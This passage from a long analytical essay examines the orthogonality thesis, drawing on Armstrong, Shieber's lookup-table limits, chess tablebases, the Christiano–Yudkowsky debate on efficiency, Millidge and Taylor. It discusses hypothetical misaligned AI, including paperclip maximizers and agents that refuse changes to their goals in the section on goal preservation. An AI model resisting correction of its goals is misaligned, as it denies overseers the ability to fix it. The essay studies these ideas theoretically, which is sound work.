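Historical examples of intelligent people show the same difference. Armstrong opens his paper with scientists of very different characters, including the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and the terrorist Ted Kaczynski. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's contrasting observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. These observations are compatible, just as a strong correlation between intelligence and goals would be compatible with a few capable paperclip maximizers. Even a real correlation among humans might not extend to machines.

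*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often confuse possibility with likelihood or independence. Its author asked readers what the thesis implies about intelligence and goals, and 14 of 16 answered that there is no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author acknowledges that some respondents may have read "no relationship" as "no logical implication". A cost-effectiveness paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues is stronger evidence. According to the post, it describes the goals of a superintelligence as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom for this, although Bostrom's thesis is only that such goals are possible.

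An argument that AI is a serious danger needs more than one possible counterexample. TheAncientGeek, another commenter on Armstrong's LessWrong post, observed that the argument has several steps, each of which must have a non-negligible probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people build a superintelligence, and a 50% chance that they could not stop it if its goals were harmful. If the chance of harmful goals is 20%, the chance of all three is 5%. If the chance of harmful goals is one in a billion, the chance of all three is one in four billion. The counterexample shows only that harmful goals are possible, which is true in both cases.

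It does contradict anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees safety. But even the inevitability claim, if true, would not guarantee safety, because the true morality might not favor human survival. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing everyone were objectively good, a superintelligence that had discovered the true morality would do it.

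Careful defenders do not argue from orthogonality alone that AI is dangerous. A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objected that a four-point argument by Yudkowsky, which begins with the thesis, shows only that AI systems will not necessarily have good goals. Another replied that Yudkowsky immediately gives further reasons why the problem might be hard to solve. According to Arbital, most practical consequences also depend on refinements of the thesis. One of these, "implementation dependence", is that the methods people could actually use to develop AI are varied enough to produce systems both with and without good goals. This is still a claim about possibility, but an agent larger than its environment cannot serve as an example of it.

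## Restricting the thesis to agents that could physically exist

One answer to the charge of triviality is to count only agents that could exist in our universe. The thesis is then that, for more or less any final goal, the laws of physics and the available matter allow a highly intelligent agent with that goal. This excludes the giant lookup table and long exhaustive searches as examples, though the thesis is still not a prediction about what people will build.

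### How long a memorized conversation can last

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation Block's machine could handle if it had to obey the laws of physics. The calculation compares the number of possible conversations, which grows with every second of talk, to the number of bits that fit into a region of space.

Shieber assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, one for each of five letters. He cites an estimate of up to 1.75 bits per letter and uses the lower figure to be on the safe side. Talk then carries about 16.7 bits a second, so there are about $2^{16.7t}$ possible conversations of $t$ seconds. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each, and has room for $S$ bits, the longest conversation it can cover is

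$$t = \frac{\log_2 S}{16.7} \text{ seconds}.$$

For storage, he allows one bit per Planck volume, a cube with sides of about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ meters, and calls this a gross overestimate. He treats the universe as a sphere with a radius of 6.9 billion light-years and calculates that it would hold about $5 \times 10^{183}$ bits, enough for the machine to talk for 36.6 seconds.

This ignores signal travel time. A reply must arrive before the test ends, so in a 36.6-second test the machine can use only storage within 36.6 light-seconds of the judge. A sphere of that radius holds enough conversations for a test of only 27.2 seconds, and the shorter test shrinks the usable sphere again. Repeating the calculation until the limit stops changing gives 27.1 seconds, or about 90 words, which no longer depends on the size or age of the universe.

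| Assumptions about the machine | Longest conversation in seconds |
|---|---|
| Fills the universe, signals take no time | 36.6 |
| The same, in a universe ten times older | 37.2 |
| Signals must arrive before the test ends | 27.1 |
| Signals must make 100 round trips during the test | 25.7 |
| Storage depends on surface area, signals must arrive in time | 18.1 |
| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimeter | 5.6 |

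The fifth row is based on work in quantum gravity, which implies that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area instead of its volume. The last row uses a storage density that Shieber considers somewhat more reasonable, and allows about 19 words.

Better hardware would help little, because doubling the storage adds only one bit to the conversation, or 0.06 seconds. Shieber's conversion of meters into Planck lengths contains an error that makes the storage about 18 times too large, and correcting it shortens the conversation by a quarter of a second. His assumptions about language matter more. A machine needs separate entries only for what the judge might say, so if the judge does half the talking, the 27-second limit roughly doubles but stays under a minute.

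Shieber concludes that no memorizing machine could pass a meaningful Turing test, and that the machine is therefore not an objection to the test. Block can respond that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. A defender of orthogonality who has accepted the physical restriction cannot respond this way, and has to find an example that does more than retrieve stored replies.

### Limits on the table and the search

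The table for ten possible observations and 100 decisions has about $10^{99}$ entries. With two actions to choose from, each entry takes one bit. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter and energy in the universe could register about $10^{90}$ bits if every degree of freedom of every particle were used. The table needs about a billion times as many bits.

Lloyd's limit rises to about $10^{120}$ bits if gravity can also store information, though he cautions that an accurate figure requires a full quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has. *The Observer World* (2026) gives a similar limit of about $10^{122}$ bits for the observable universe. The table would fit within either of these, so whether it is impossible depends on which limit is correct. But the difference between the limits has little effect on how long an agent could rely on a table. Each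 additional decision multiplies the entries by ten, so $10^{90}$ bits are enough for about 90 decisions and $10^{122}$ bits for about 122, which is two minutes at one decision a second.

Exhaustive search would require too much computation. Lloyd estimates that the universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since it began. The 100-decision game has $10^{129}$ possible courses of events, so searching them all would take a billion times as many operations, even at one operation each. Physics rules out these two methods of playing the game but leaves open what other methods can do.

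### Chess endgames

Lookup tables for perfect play do exist for some chess endgames. An endgame tablebase covers every legal position with a small number of pieces and records whether the player to move will win, draw or lose if both sides play perfectly. Most also record some measure of the distance to victory. To choose a move, a program looks up the positions its moves would lead to and picks the move with the best result.

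Programs fill in a tablebase by retrograde analysis, which works backward from the end of the game. A program finds the positions that White can win as follows.

1. It lists every position with the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks the positions in which Black is checkmated.
3. It marks the positions in which White has a move that leads to a marked position.
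4. It marks the positions in which every move Black has leads to a marked position.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new.

The program does the same for Black's wins, and every position left over is a draw. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the tables with fewer pieces first. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, so among tables with the same number of pieces, the program has to build those with fewer pawns first.

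The largest complete set covers seven pieces. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, it contains 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. It took five months to generate, partly on a machine with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. In one of its positions, with perfect play from both sides, White needs 1,034 half-moves to force a winning capture.

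A game of chess starts with 32 pieces. With only eight on the board, there are about $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ positions, almost a hundred times as many as with seven. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, describes a partial eight-piece set that takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). It covers only positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's way forward. These make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach. Lichess considers the full set "not on the horizon". Programmers are working toward it, and a forum thread, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimates that the largest files would take up about five terabytes each.

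Tablebases are as small as they are because they have one entry per position, whereas the table in the orthogonality proof has one per history. Thousands of different games can lead to the same position, and the best continuation is usually the same for all of them. But how many histories a table can merge depends on the goal. In the 100-pull lever game, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible needs to know only the latest color, so eleven entries are enough. An agent that wants exactly 50 paperclips also has to keep count. Chess has a similar complication, because players can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the board doesn't show how many such moves have passed. Storing every history separately lets the proof use the same kind of table for every goal, but it also makes the table too large to exist.

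### Playing to lose

In losing chess, also called antichess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. Captures are compulsory and the king is an ordinary piece. Watkins proved in *Losing Chess* that White can force a win by opening with 1. e3, which moves the king's pawn one square, whereas nobody has solved ordinary chess from the starting position. His programs examined about $10^{16}$ positions, which would have taken a single processor core 200 to 300 years. The finished proof has about 863 million positions and relies on 400 megabytes of four-piece tablebases. *Antichess*, a later project by several players, found that White needs fewer than 80 moves.

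Retrograde analysis also works for losing chess, because the aim of the game affects the analysis only by determining which positions count as won. Baccala (2009), in *The Hoffman Reference Guide*, documents a tablebase generator whose rules can be set to "normal" or "suicide". In *Suicide chess tablebases (stalemated player wins)*, a user called niklasf asked for tables in which a player with no legal moves wins. Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator behind the seven-piece set, replied that his generator for losing chess used a different rule for this case, and that changing it should take one line of code.

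Reversing the aim of chess took more than one line of code, mainly because the other rules changed too. Compulsory captures needed special code, and positions without kings allow more combinations of pieces. De Man's six-piece tables take up about 385 gigabytes for losing chess, compared with about 150 for ordinary chess according to *syzygy1/tb*, the documentation of his generator. But compulsory captures made the opening easier to solve. Black has only one legal move in about 87% of the positions in Watkins's proof where Black is to move.

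So two real machines with opposite aims can both play perfectly, and the same method produced both. This is better evidence than the giant table, because the machines exist and anyone can test them. But it supports a more limited conclusion, because retrograde analysis needs a complete list of positions, a known set of final positions and exact rules for moving between positions. Even a small error in the rules can corrupt the result. Watkins explains on his project page, *Losing Chess*, that a bug in handling one unusual type of pawn capture made some of his four-piece tables wrong, and he had to revise the proof in 2019.

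An agent that makes paperclips in the world sees only part of its surroundings, has to learn how they work, and has no list of final positions to start from. It could also face far too many situations to list in a table. A room containing only 300 light switches has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, which is more than Lloyd's limit on the number of bits that all matter and energy could store.

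Outside his tablebases, Watkins had to use rules of thumb to decide which moves to examine first, and these sometimes misled him. In one line of play he spent 14 months on the wrong fifth move because his methods did not lead him to the right one. Once an agent depends on such rules, its success with one goal no longer guarantees success with another.

### Armstrong's unlimited designer

Armstrong tries to extend the thesis from ideal agents to real ones without relying on any particular method. He considers agents that could exist in our world, whether or not people could build them or would be likely to.

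1. Imagine an agent with unlimited resources and the goal $G$.
2. Its task is to design and train an AI system that could exist in our world and would achieve $G$.
3. With its vast intelligence, it designs the system that is as effective at this as any real system can be.
4. That system could exist in our world, even though its designer could not.

The designer's role in the argument is to pick the best design from a list. If a physical agent can contain at most $10^{120}$ bits, there are only finitely many possible designs, so for any goal at least one of them scores at least as high as every other. The last step of the lookup-table proof is the same, except that it picks from tables instead of designs that fit in the universe. This shows that a best possible agent for $G$ exists, but that agent may still be bad at achieving $G$.

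Suppose an agent's goal is to open a lock that is set to a random 500-bit combination after the agent is built. An unlimited agent could try every combination. A physical agent that made $10^{120}$ guesses would have about one chance in $3 \times 10^{30}$ of opening it. Failing would not make the agent stupid, since no design could do better with the same resources. Armstrong similarly argues that an intelligent agent could pursue an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic, and notes that mathematicians have occasionally tried to prove logic inconsistent.

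A more worrying possibility for a defender is that a goal might limit an agent for reasons other than the goal's difficulty. Suppose the best physically possible agent for promoting human welfare achieves 90% of what an unlimited agent could, while the best for making paperclips achieves only 5%, because every real planner with the paperclip goal neglects its own upkeep. The designer argument works equally well here, since 5% is still the maximum. It therefore gives no reason to think that the two agents are equally capable, or that the paperclip agent is highly capable at all.

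A designer that can predict the future of our world also poses a problem, because the most effective paperclip maker might then be a simple device that carries out a recorded list of actions, each timed to have the right effect. It would be small and extremely successful, but it would fail as soon as anything differed from the prediction. Armstrong's criterion for intelligence is success in general situations, so he needs a designer that optimizes for many possible worlds or does not know which one its agent will face. The best agent would then have to cope with surprises, but how well it could do so for a given goal remains open.

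### What a denier has to accept

Armstrong answers that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe there is at least one goal $G$ for which all of the following are true.

1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal $G$ can exist.
2. A being with that goal and unlimited resources, intelligence and time would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years, huge resources and extensive knowledge of AI.
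4. A human society with large resources that was highly motivated to achieve $G$ could not do so.
5. The same is true of every possible alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, could produce a highly efficient agent that follows $G$.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one either.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims" and says that the later ones all follow from the first and illustrate its strength. The list suits his purpose, since he writes in a note to the online draft that the paper is mainly for philosophers and succeeds if it forces people who expect that intelligent machines will find the right morality to argue for that view.

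The length of the list adds less to the argument than it seems to. Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, so a motivated society would fail to design one even with a million years, as would every alien society and every evolutionary process. These consequences are no more surprising than the physical law behind them. Someone who has a reason to believe claim 1 can accept claims 2, 3 and 5 without contradicting any observation, because nobody has observed unlimited beings, million-year projects or aliens.

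Claim 4 is the strongest because there is evidence about it. Armstrong counts the society as the algorithm, and writes that the claim seems to contradict everything we know about human nature. Human societies physically exist. Unlike a lookup table, they also predict, plan, learn and deal with unforeseen situations, and they use the same abilities for very different ends. A society can do almost any task at least as well as its best member, so it comes close to Armstrong's standard for superhuman AI, which is to exceed the best human at almost everything.

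Losing chess is a small example. Its aim is as arbitrary as making paperclips, yet Watkins spent years working on a solution as a hobby, and others spent long periods shortening it. Having a pointless goal didn't make any of them worse at planning.

### Which goals a society can have

The most obvious objection is that a society would pursue paperclips only as a means, while the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. Armstrong suggests motivating the society in claim 3 with a truthful and powerful being that promises it great benefits if it designs an algorithm with goal $G$, threatens to destroy everyone if it fails, and adds that nobody will ever use the algorithm. People who work under such a threat want to survive, so the objection applies to them too.

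Armstrong replies later in the paper that a gun to someone's head changes what that person works for but not how intelligent they are. He proposes combining the threatened agent and the person with the gun into one system. The part that makes the threat need not be clever, because it only has to measure whether $G$ is being achieved and punish the rest of the system if it isn't. By his behavioral definition of a goal, the combined system has $G$ as its goal, whatever its members want. A corporation that pays its employees works in a similar way.

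This reply is reasonable as long as the threat holds. If the workers can disarm the enforcer or falsify the paperclip count, they will stop making paperclips, while an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would continue. Armstrong expects a humanlike agent under threat to soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to sympathize with their captors. That may happen, but a critic could reasonably ask for more evidence than the hostage analogy before accepting that a whole society would do the same.

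A critic could also deny that the society would stay motivated. Claim 4 assumes high motivation, so the critic can accept that a society devoted to paperclips would make a great many and still think that any sufficiently capable society would eventually reconsider. Some societies have pursued terrible goals efficiently for years or decades, but these examples cannot show what a far more capable society would do over a million years.

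With these reservations, the example covers a wide range of goals. Some people already have very strange final goals. Armstrong lists religious saints, serial killers, instinctive accountants and self-cannibals. People will do an even wider range of things for money or under threat, and his examples include walking dogs, bombing villages and putting sharks into tanks. The combined system mainly requires that the enforcer can measure progress, which is much easier for a strange goal like making paperclips than for helping people live meaningful lives.

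The society is a poor example for some goals that matter in debates about AI. If $G$ is the extinction of humanity, a threat to kill everyone gives people no reason to cooperate. Claim 3 covers this case better than claim 4, since the society only has to design an algorithm that nobody will run. But then the evidence from what societies have done no longer applies directly.

### What remains to be proved

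The restricted thesis needs a physical agent for each goal, and the agent has to reach some fixed standard of capability. Let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ could exist in our universe, $H(x,g)$ that it has the final goal $g$, and $C(x)$ its capability across varied situations. For a high level $c$, the thesis is

$$\forall g\,\exists x\,\bigl(P(x) \wedge H(x,g) \wedge C(x) \ge c\bigr).$$

The designer argument shows that if any physical agents have goal $g$, one of them is the best, but it doesn't show that this agent reaches $c$. Tablebases play perfectly for two opposed goals, but only in a tiny closed world. Motivated societies have general capability, so they support the thesis for many measurable goals at roughly the level human organizations have reached, provided an imposed goal can count as final. For much higher levels, Armstrong mainly argues that the alternative seems implausible.

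*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes his paper for moving between theoretical possibility and something stronger. The physical version is still a claim about possibility, so a defender does not have to show that anyone could find the design, or that the agent could compete with agents that have other goals. A society forced to make paperclips could be an example even if every rival with a more ordinary goal would outperform it.

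## Restricting the thesis to efficient agents

On a more demanding version of the thesis, for each tractable goal, meaning one that is not itself too hard to pursue, there can be an agent with that goal that is about as capable as any other agent with the same time, memory and energy. This is close to the strong thesis, that an agent need be no less efficient than its goal requires.

Let $x$ range over physically possible agents and $g$ over tractable goals. Write $R(x)$ for the resources an agent uses, $C(x)$ for its capability at generally useful tasks such as research and engineering, and $C_{\max}(r)$ for the highest capability any agent can reach with resources $r$. The efficient version is then

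$$\forall g\,\exists x\,\bigl(H(x,g) \wedge R(x) \le r \wedge C(x) \ge (1-d)\,C_{\max}(r)\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the largest handicap the thesis allows, such as 0.05 for 5%. A society that makes paperclips under threat could easily fail this test.

### Why brute force fails the test

A lookup table wastes almost all the memory it gets. In the lever game with ten colors and 100 pulls, a table with room for a million entries can cover every history for only the first six pulls. An agent that uses this table and then pulls at random makes about 53 paperclips on average, while an agent with eleven short instructions makes all 100.

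Exhaustive search wastes computing time in the same way. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 LessWrong post argued that an agent that simulates its options and picks the best gets very little from each computation. The commenter thought that $10^{40}$ operations per second could probably support a superintelligent mind, but that an agent using exhaustive search at that speed would be dumber than a housecat on many tasks.

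The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a cat-sized robot has 100 possible movements and chooses a new one ten times a second. There are $10^{40}$ sequences of 20 movements, so even with a perfect model of the world and only one operation per sequence, the robot would need $10^{40}$ operations to check every plan for the next two seconds, and a cat stalking a bird has to plan further ahead than that.

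The commenter added that for some worlds and goals, but not others, an agent can save an enormous amount of computation by working backward from the desired result. A defender can accept this, because the thesis already allows for goals that are hard to achieve. To refute the efficient version, a critic needs a goal that is easy to achieve but still makes the agent pursuing it less capable.

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why faster computers would not make brute force practical. A conversation table like Block's grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson contrasts exponential growth with polynomial growth, such as $n^2$. For $n = 100$, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. He considers this gap more informative than the one between $n$ and $2n$ steps, which depends too much on details of technology,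 or the one between finite and infinite, which ignores most distinctions people care about. The lookup-table proof shows only that a finite agent is enough.

He also gives an example of what brute force misses. People immediately see why 1,001 pigeons can't go into 1,000 holes with at most one in each, but the puzzle-solving programs of the time would try arrangements for an exponential number of steps.

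The limits of complexity theory also make the efficient version hard to disprove. Aaronson considers the speculation that every program able to pass the Turing test is exponentially inefficient, so that the lookup table is essentially the best possible design. He knew of no compelling evidence for this, and thought that even if it were true, there was little hope of proving it with the mathematics of 2011, because it is so hard to prove that a task needs a large amount of computation. Someone who claims that every paperclip maximizer must be exponentially inefficient faces the same problem. Aaronson credits Gil Kalai with another possibility, that an efficient program exists but finding it would take exponential resources. The efficient version of orthogonality would still be true in that case, because it requires only that the agent could exist.

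### Christiano and Yudkowsky on how efficient is enough

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this version in the comments on Arbital's article. Some readers, including Yudkowsky, had voted on the site that orthogonality was 99% likely, which surprised Christiano. He asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents could include an arbitrarily dumb search with arbitrarily large computing power, or also had to be arbitrarily efficient. He thought that requiring efficiency made more sense and mattered for forecasting. He also thought it was the only option if "can exist" meant physically possible, since any physical agent probably has limited resources. He wrote that 99% "seems clearly crazy" if efficiency is required.

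Yudkowsky proposed that orthogonality would count as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about 100% as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed that 95% would not be enough. He had in mind asymptotic equality, where the efficiency gap shrinks toward zero as agents become more sophisticated.

These standards differ mainly in what kinds of overhead they allow. Suppose a goal takes up a million extra bits of memory, however large the agent is. This is 10% of the memory of an agent with ten million bits but only 0.0001% for an agent with a trillion, so the goal passes Christiano's test. If every part of the agent instead needs 3% more memory to serve the goal, the handicap stays at 3% at any size, so the goal passes Yudkowsky's test but fails Christiano's.

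Christiano would have called orthogonality "very likely" if the thesis required only 50% efficiency, but even then he would not have been 99% confident in it. He also pointed out that the thesis has to hold for every goal, and he thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the exception. He therefore expected most plausible failures of orthogonality to be bad news.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not said 99% lightly and worried that they were discussing different things. Christiano answered that the only robust argument he knew was that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal, which he said "doesn't speak to efficiency". He found even that argument "a bit dicey". His criticism is correct about tables and exhaustive searches, which work equally well for every goal but fall so far short of $C_{\max}(r)$ that they provide no evidence about whether $d$ could be 5% or even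 50%.

He preferred a strict standard partly because he thought it was easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%. Aiming for asymptotic equality protects against this mistake. Percentages also have a drawback, since they can express small gaps of the kind Aaronson distrusts. Whether an agent is 95% or 90% as efficient as another may depend on the hardware, or on how many bits of memory count as equal to one second of computing.

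### What a handicap costs in a race

Christiano used a simple model to estimate how much a small handicap would matter. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity has a log-normal distribution, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of $\ln 2$, so about two-thirds of projects are between half and twice as productive as the median.

A project with handicap $d$ wins if its luck makes up for the handicap. The difference between two such logarithms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2$, or about 0.98, so the chance of winning is

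$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(1-d)}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a 5% handicap, $\ln 0.95$ is about −0.051. Dividing by 0.98 gives −0.052, and 48% of the curve lies below that. This is Christiano's figure.

He noted that the disadvantage grows if the race is longer and the randomness averages out. The last column below is for the case where each project's luck changes 100 times during the race and the project with the higher average logarithm wins.

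| Handicap | Chance of winning | Chance if luck changes 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 30% |
| 50% | 24% | Less than one in a trillion |
| 90% | 0.9% | Practically zero |

Christiano called a 5% handicap "regrettable but far from catastrophic". Given his other views, he estimated the loss at perhaps tenths of a percent, and he hoped that even slight coordination between projects would avoid it. But in the model, an agent half as efficient as its rivals could win a short race by luck but would almost certainly lose a long one, so 50% efficiency may be too weak a standard.

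### The agent paid to make paperclips

The best-known positive argument for the efficient version is the thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips. Arbital argues that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well as an agent that made them for a large enough payment, because both would have to answer the same factual questions. This argument doesn't use lookup tables. The paid agent can be as efficient as any possible agent, and according to the argument, wanting paperclips for their own sake would not make it less efficient.

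One objection is that agents that value resources for themselves will always be better at acquiring them than agents that need resources only to make something else. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* replies by working through a paperclip maximizer's plan. The agent needs matter to make paperclips, so it builds space probes to find matter, collects materials to build the probes, and lays rails and pushes a controller upward to move the titanium. An agent that simply hoarded matter would need the same probes and rails. Both agents must keep each step from spoiling the later ones, and adding "and then make paperclips" to the end of this long chain should make planning only slightly harder.

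The article also uses chess programs as an example. The best ones choose the move that gives the best chance of winning the whole game, and they protect the queen when that helps. They do not contain separate parts that compete to protect the queen or control the center even when doing so makes winning less likely.

The article then supposes that a goal such as human flourishing does require 5% more computing, perhaps because the agent has to check that none of its own computations are conscious and suffering. It argues that the agent should do the extra computing, since helpers that needed less but kept all the resources they gathered would be useless to it. This is a good account of what the agent would choose, but it does not show that the agent would keep up with rivals that have no such checks to make. An extra 5% is enough to fail Christiano's standard.

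A more serious gap, which Geraschenko noticed, is that the argument compares how hard goals are to achieve but not how hard they are to keep. People who make paperclips for money still have their curiosity, fear and ambition, and these motives may be part of what makes them capable. Arbital answers that an agent doesn't need curiosity if it knows that research will lead to more paperclips. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* objects that an agent might work out the best plan and still be unable to follow it. If its incentives require steady progress in making paperclips, it may be unable to spend a thousand years on quantum physics first. But impatience is separate from the goal. The efficient version needs only one sufficiently patient paperclip maximizer, so the objection succeeds only if patience is harder to combine with some goals than with others.

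### An oracle that serves any goal

Armstrong argues that if orthogonality is false, nobody can build an oracle, meaning a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone could build one, a less intelligent agent with any goal could use it.

1. Take a human-level AI with the goal $G$.
2. Connect it to the oracle.
3. For each decision, let it ask what would happen if it took each of the available actions.
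4. Let it take the action that leads to the most $G$.

The combined system is then a superintelligence with the goal $G$. Armstrong adds that any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions and choose among them. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to believe that only agents with certain goals can have this general skill.

The idea that prediction is neutral between goals also appears in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two excellent predictors will mostly agree because there is only one reality to predict, but two agents that are excellent at steering the world can steer it toward different outcomes.

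The oracle argument has a weakness in step 3 if it is meant to show efficiency. Suppose a plan consists of 20 choices with ten options each. There are $10^{20}$ plans, and asking about all of them would take more than 3,000 years at a billion questions per second. The AI could ask only 200 questions, one for each option at each choice, if the oracle's answers assumed that the AI would make all its later choices as well as possible. But to answer this way, the oracle would have to work out the best later choices for $G$. The oracle would then be doing the planning itself, and the argument has to prove that it can do this efficiently for any goal.

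An oracle also has to decide what to learn. Arbital's article acknowledges that an efficient agent must choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing time on, and that this choice seems to require some ranking of what matters. It replies that most goals require much the same research. This is plausible for physics and engineering, but less so for more specialized knowledge. For example, an agent that makes paperclips needs to know a great deal about steel but little about the history of opera.

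*General agents contain world models* gives some support to the idea of a reusable predictor. It concludes that agents must have learned a model of their world if they can achieve many different goals, up to some maximum complexity, with a limited rate of failure compared to an optimal agent. But it doesn't compare them with the best agent that has the same resources, and it doesn't show that an agent with a single goal would gain anything by learning a model that also serves other goals.

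### Designs that keep their goals

Arbital's article argues that an agent normally has a reason to keep its goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would expect people to die as a result. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would refuse a change that would lead it to make fewer paperclips.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that an agent need not preserve its goals to be good at choosing means to ends. And Geraschenko pointed out that an agent that tries to keep its preferences may be unable to become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

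Research on tiling agents is meant to show that an agent can design successors without losing its goals. Arbital's article reports no sign that these designs work only for some utility functions. It concludes that a critic must hold the odd belief that researchers can make these algorithms efficient when the goal is to protect all sapient life but not when it is to make paperclips.

This is reasonable evidence, but these agents are far from efficient because their computing times are doubly exponential. Designs based on AIXI have a similar limitation. Hutter wrote that the best result he could think of would be an agent that stays within a given time limit per step and is at least as intelligent as every program with the same limit. This standard is the equal-resources test for agents that seek reward, and he warned that such an agent might not exist. His substitute, AIXI-tl, takes about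 $10^{30}$ times the limit per step if it considers programs of up to 100 bits.

Making such a design efficient would require shortcuts, and until someone finds them, nobody can check whether they would work regardless of the agent's goal. But a critic who expects them to work better for one goal than another needs a reason. Arbital notes that there is no known reason to expect efficient happiness maximizers but not efficient paperclip maximizers.

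### Three ways a goal could slow an agent down

Christiano offered some possible reasons without claiming that any of them was true. He thought the general point that "we really don't know what's going on here" probably mattered more.

Systems that simply want to expand their own influence may have a built-in advantage. Christiano imagined a powerful agent with many internal processes, some of which would spread because they were good at spreading, not because they served the agent's goal. An agent with a definite goal would have to keep suppressing these processes, while an agent with simple values might save that effort by letting the competition among them change its character. The chess example partly answers this, since programs that choose moves for the sake of the whole game play better than collections of competing urges. But a chess program has a fixed design and a short task, and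 the problem Christiano described would arise in large agents that change over long periods.

Another possibility is that the most useful algorithms optimize what an agent senses, as AIXI does, and that redirecting them toward goals about the outside world takes a constant fraction of the agent's resources. If that fraction were 3%, the thesis could still hold by Yudkowsky's standard but would fail by Christiano's.

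The last possibility is that there is no goal-neutral way to organize behavior above a certain scale. Literal orthogonality seems to require very large computations that are mostly independent of the agent's goals. Suppose an agent with $10^{15}$ bits of memory uses only 0.0000001% of it, or a million bits, to represent its goal. Those bits cannot influence every detail of what the rest of the system does. A more complex goal might therefore require at least slightly more work throughout the system. An agent could store a complex goal indirectly, for instance as "whatever is written in that envelope", but Christiano noted that even this may take more space than the simplest goal.

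### The price of flexibility

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains more specifically why an agent with a replaceable goal needs more computing. He describes an agent with three separate parts: a model of the world, a planner, and a reward function that ranks the predicted results. Its owner can replace the reward function without changing the other parts. But planning from scratch at every step takes a great deal of computing, so engineers often train systems that learn directly which actions bring reward. These systems need much less computing to run, but a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another. A system can save even more computing if it never learns facts that are irrelevant to its reward.

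Millidge concludes that full flexibility is "prohibitively expensive" and that practical systems will give up some of it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the related point that what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

Commenters on Millidge's post objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents someone could design, not whether a finished agent can switch goals. Millidge agreed that this distinction was important and moved it from a footnote into the main text, where he explains that his argument is only about agents switching goals while running.

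In the lever game, one specialist can make the most paperclips with eleven instructions, and another can make the fewest with eleven different ones. An agent that can switch between the two goals needs something extra, but the two specialists are equally efficient. A specialist that makes exactly 50 paperclips needs a counter, but the task itself requires it, since anyone paid to make exactly 50 would need one too.

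Millidge's argument therefore does not refute the efficient version, but it weakens some of the evidence for it. The oracle and the designs that leave the utility function open are flexible agents. If the most efficient agents are specialists, the fact that flexible designs work with every goal is weak evidence that a specialist for every goal could be equally efficient.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

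In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against both the strong thesis and the opposite view, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. On Taylor's view, more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree, and agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same.

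One of Taylor's arguments is that limited computing power makes values correlate with intelligence. Maximizing expected utility exactly is intractable in complex environments, so a defender who starts with an agent that does this has already assumed extremely high intelligence. Real agents have to approximate, and the less intelligent ones will often have inconsistent preferences, which they lose as they improve. This is a good objection to proofs that start with a perfect maximizer. But consistency restricts only the form of an agent's preferences, and a preference for paperclips can be as consistent as any other.

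Another argument is that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. Suppose an agent thinks that rain and sun are equally likely, and that it gains 4 points by carrying an umbrella in rain and loses 3 by carrying one in sun. A second agent thinks rain is twice as likely as sun, but gains only 2 points from the umbrella in rain and still loses 3 in sun. The first expects to gain half a point and the second a third of a point, so both carry the umbrella. Doubling the weight of one possibility and halving the points at stake in it never changes a choice. Taylor reasons that since beliefs are not independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either, but considers this argument weaker than the one about limited computing power. The argument shows that an observer can't always separate an agent's beliefs from its values, but not that the agent can't store them separately or that doing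 so would be inefficient.

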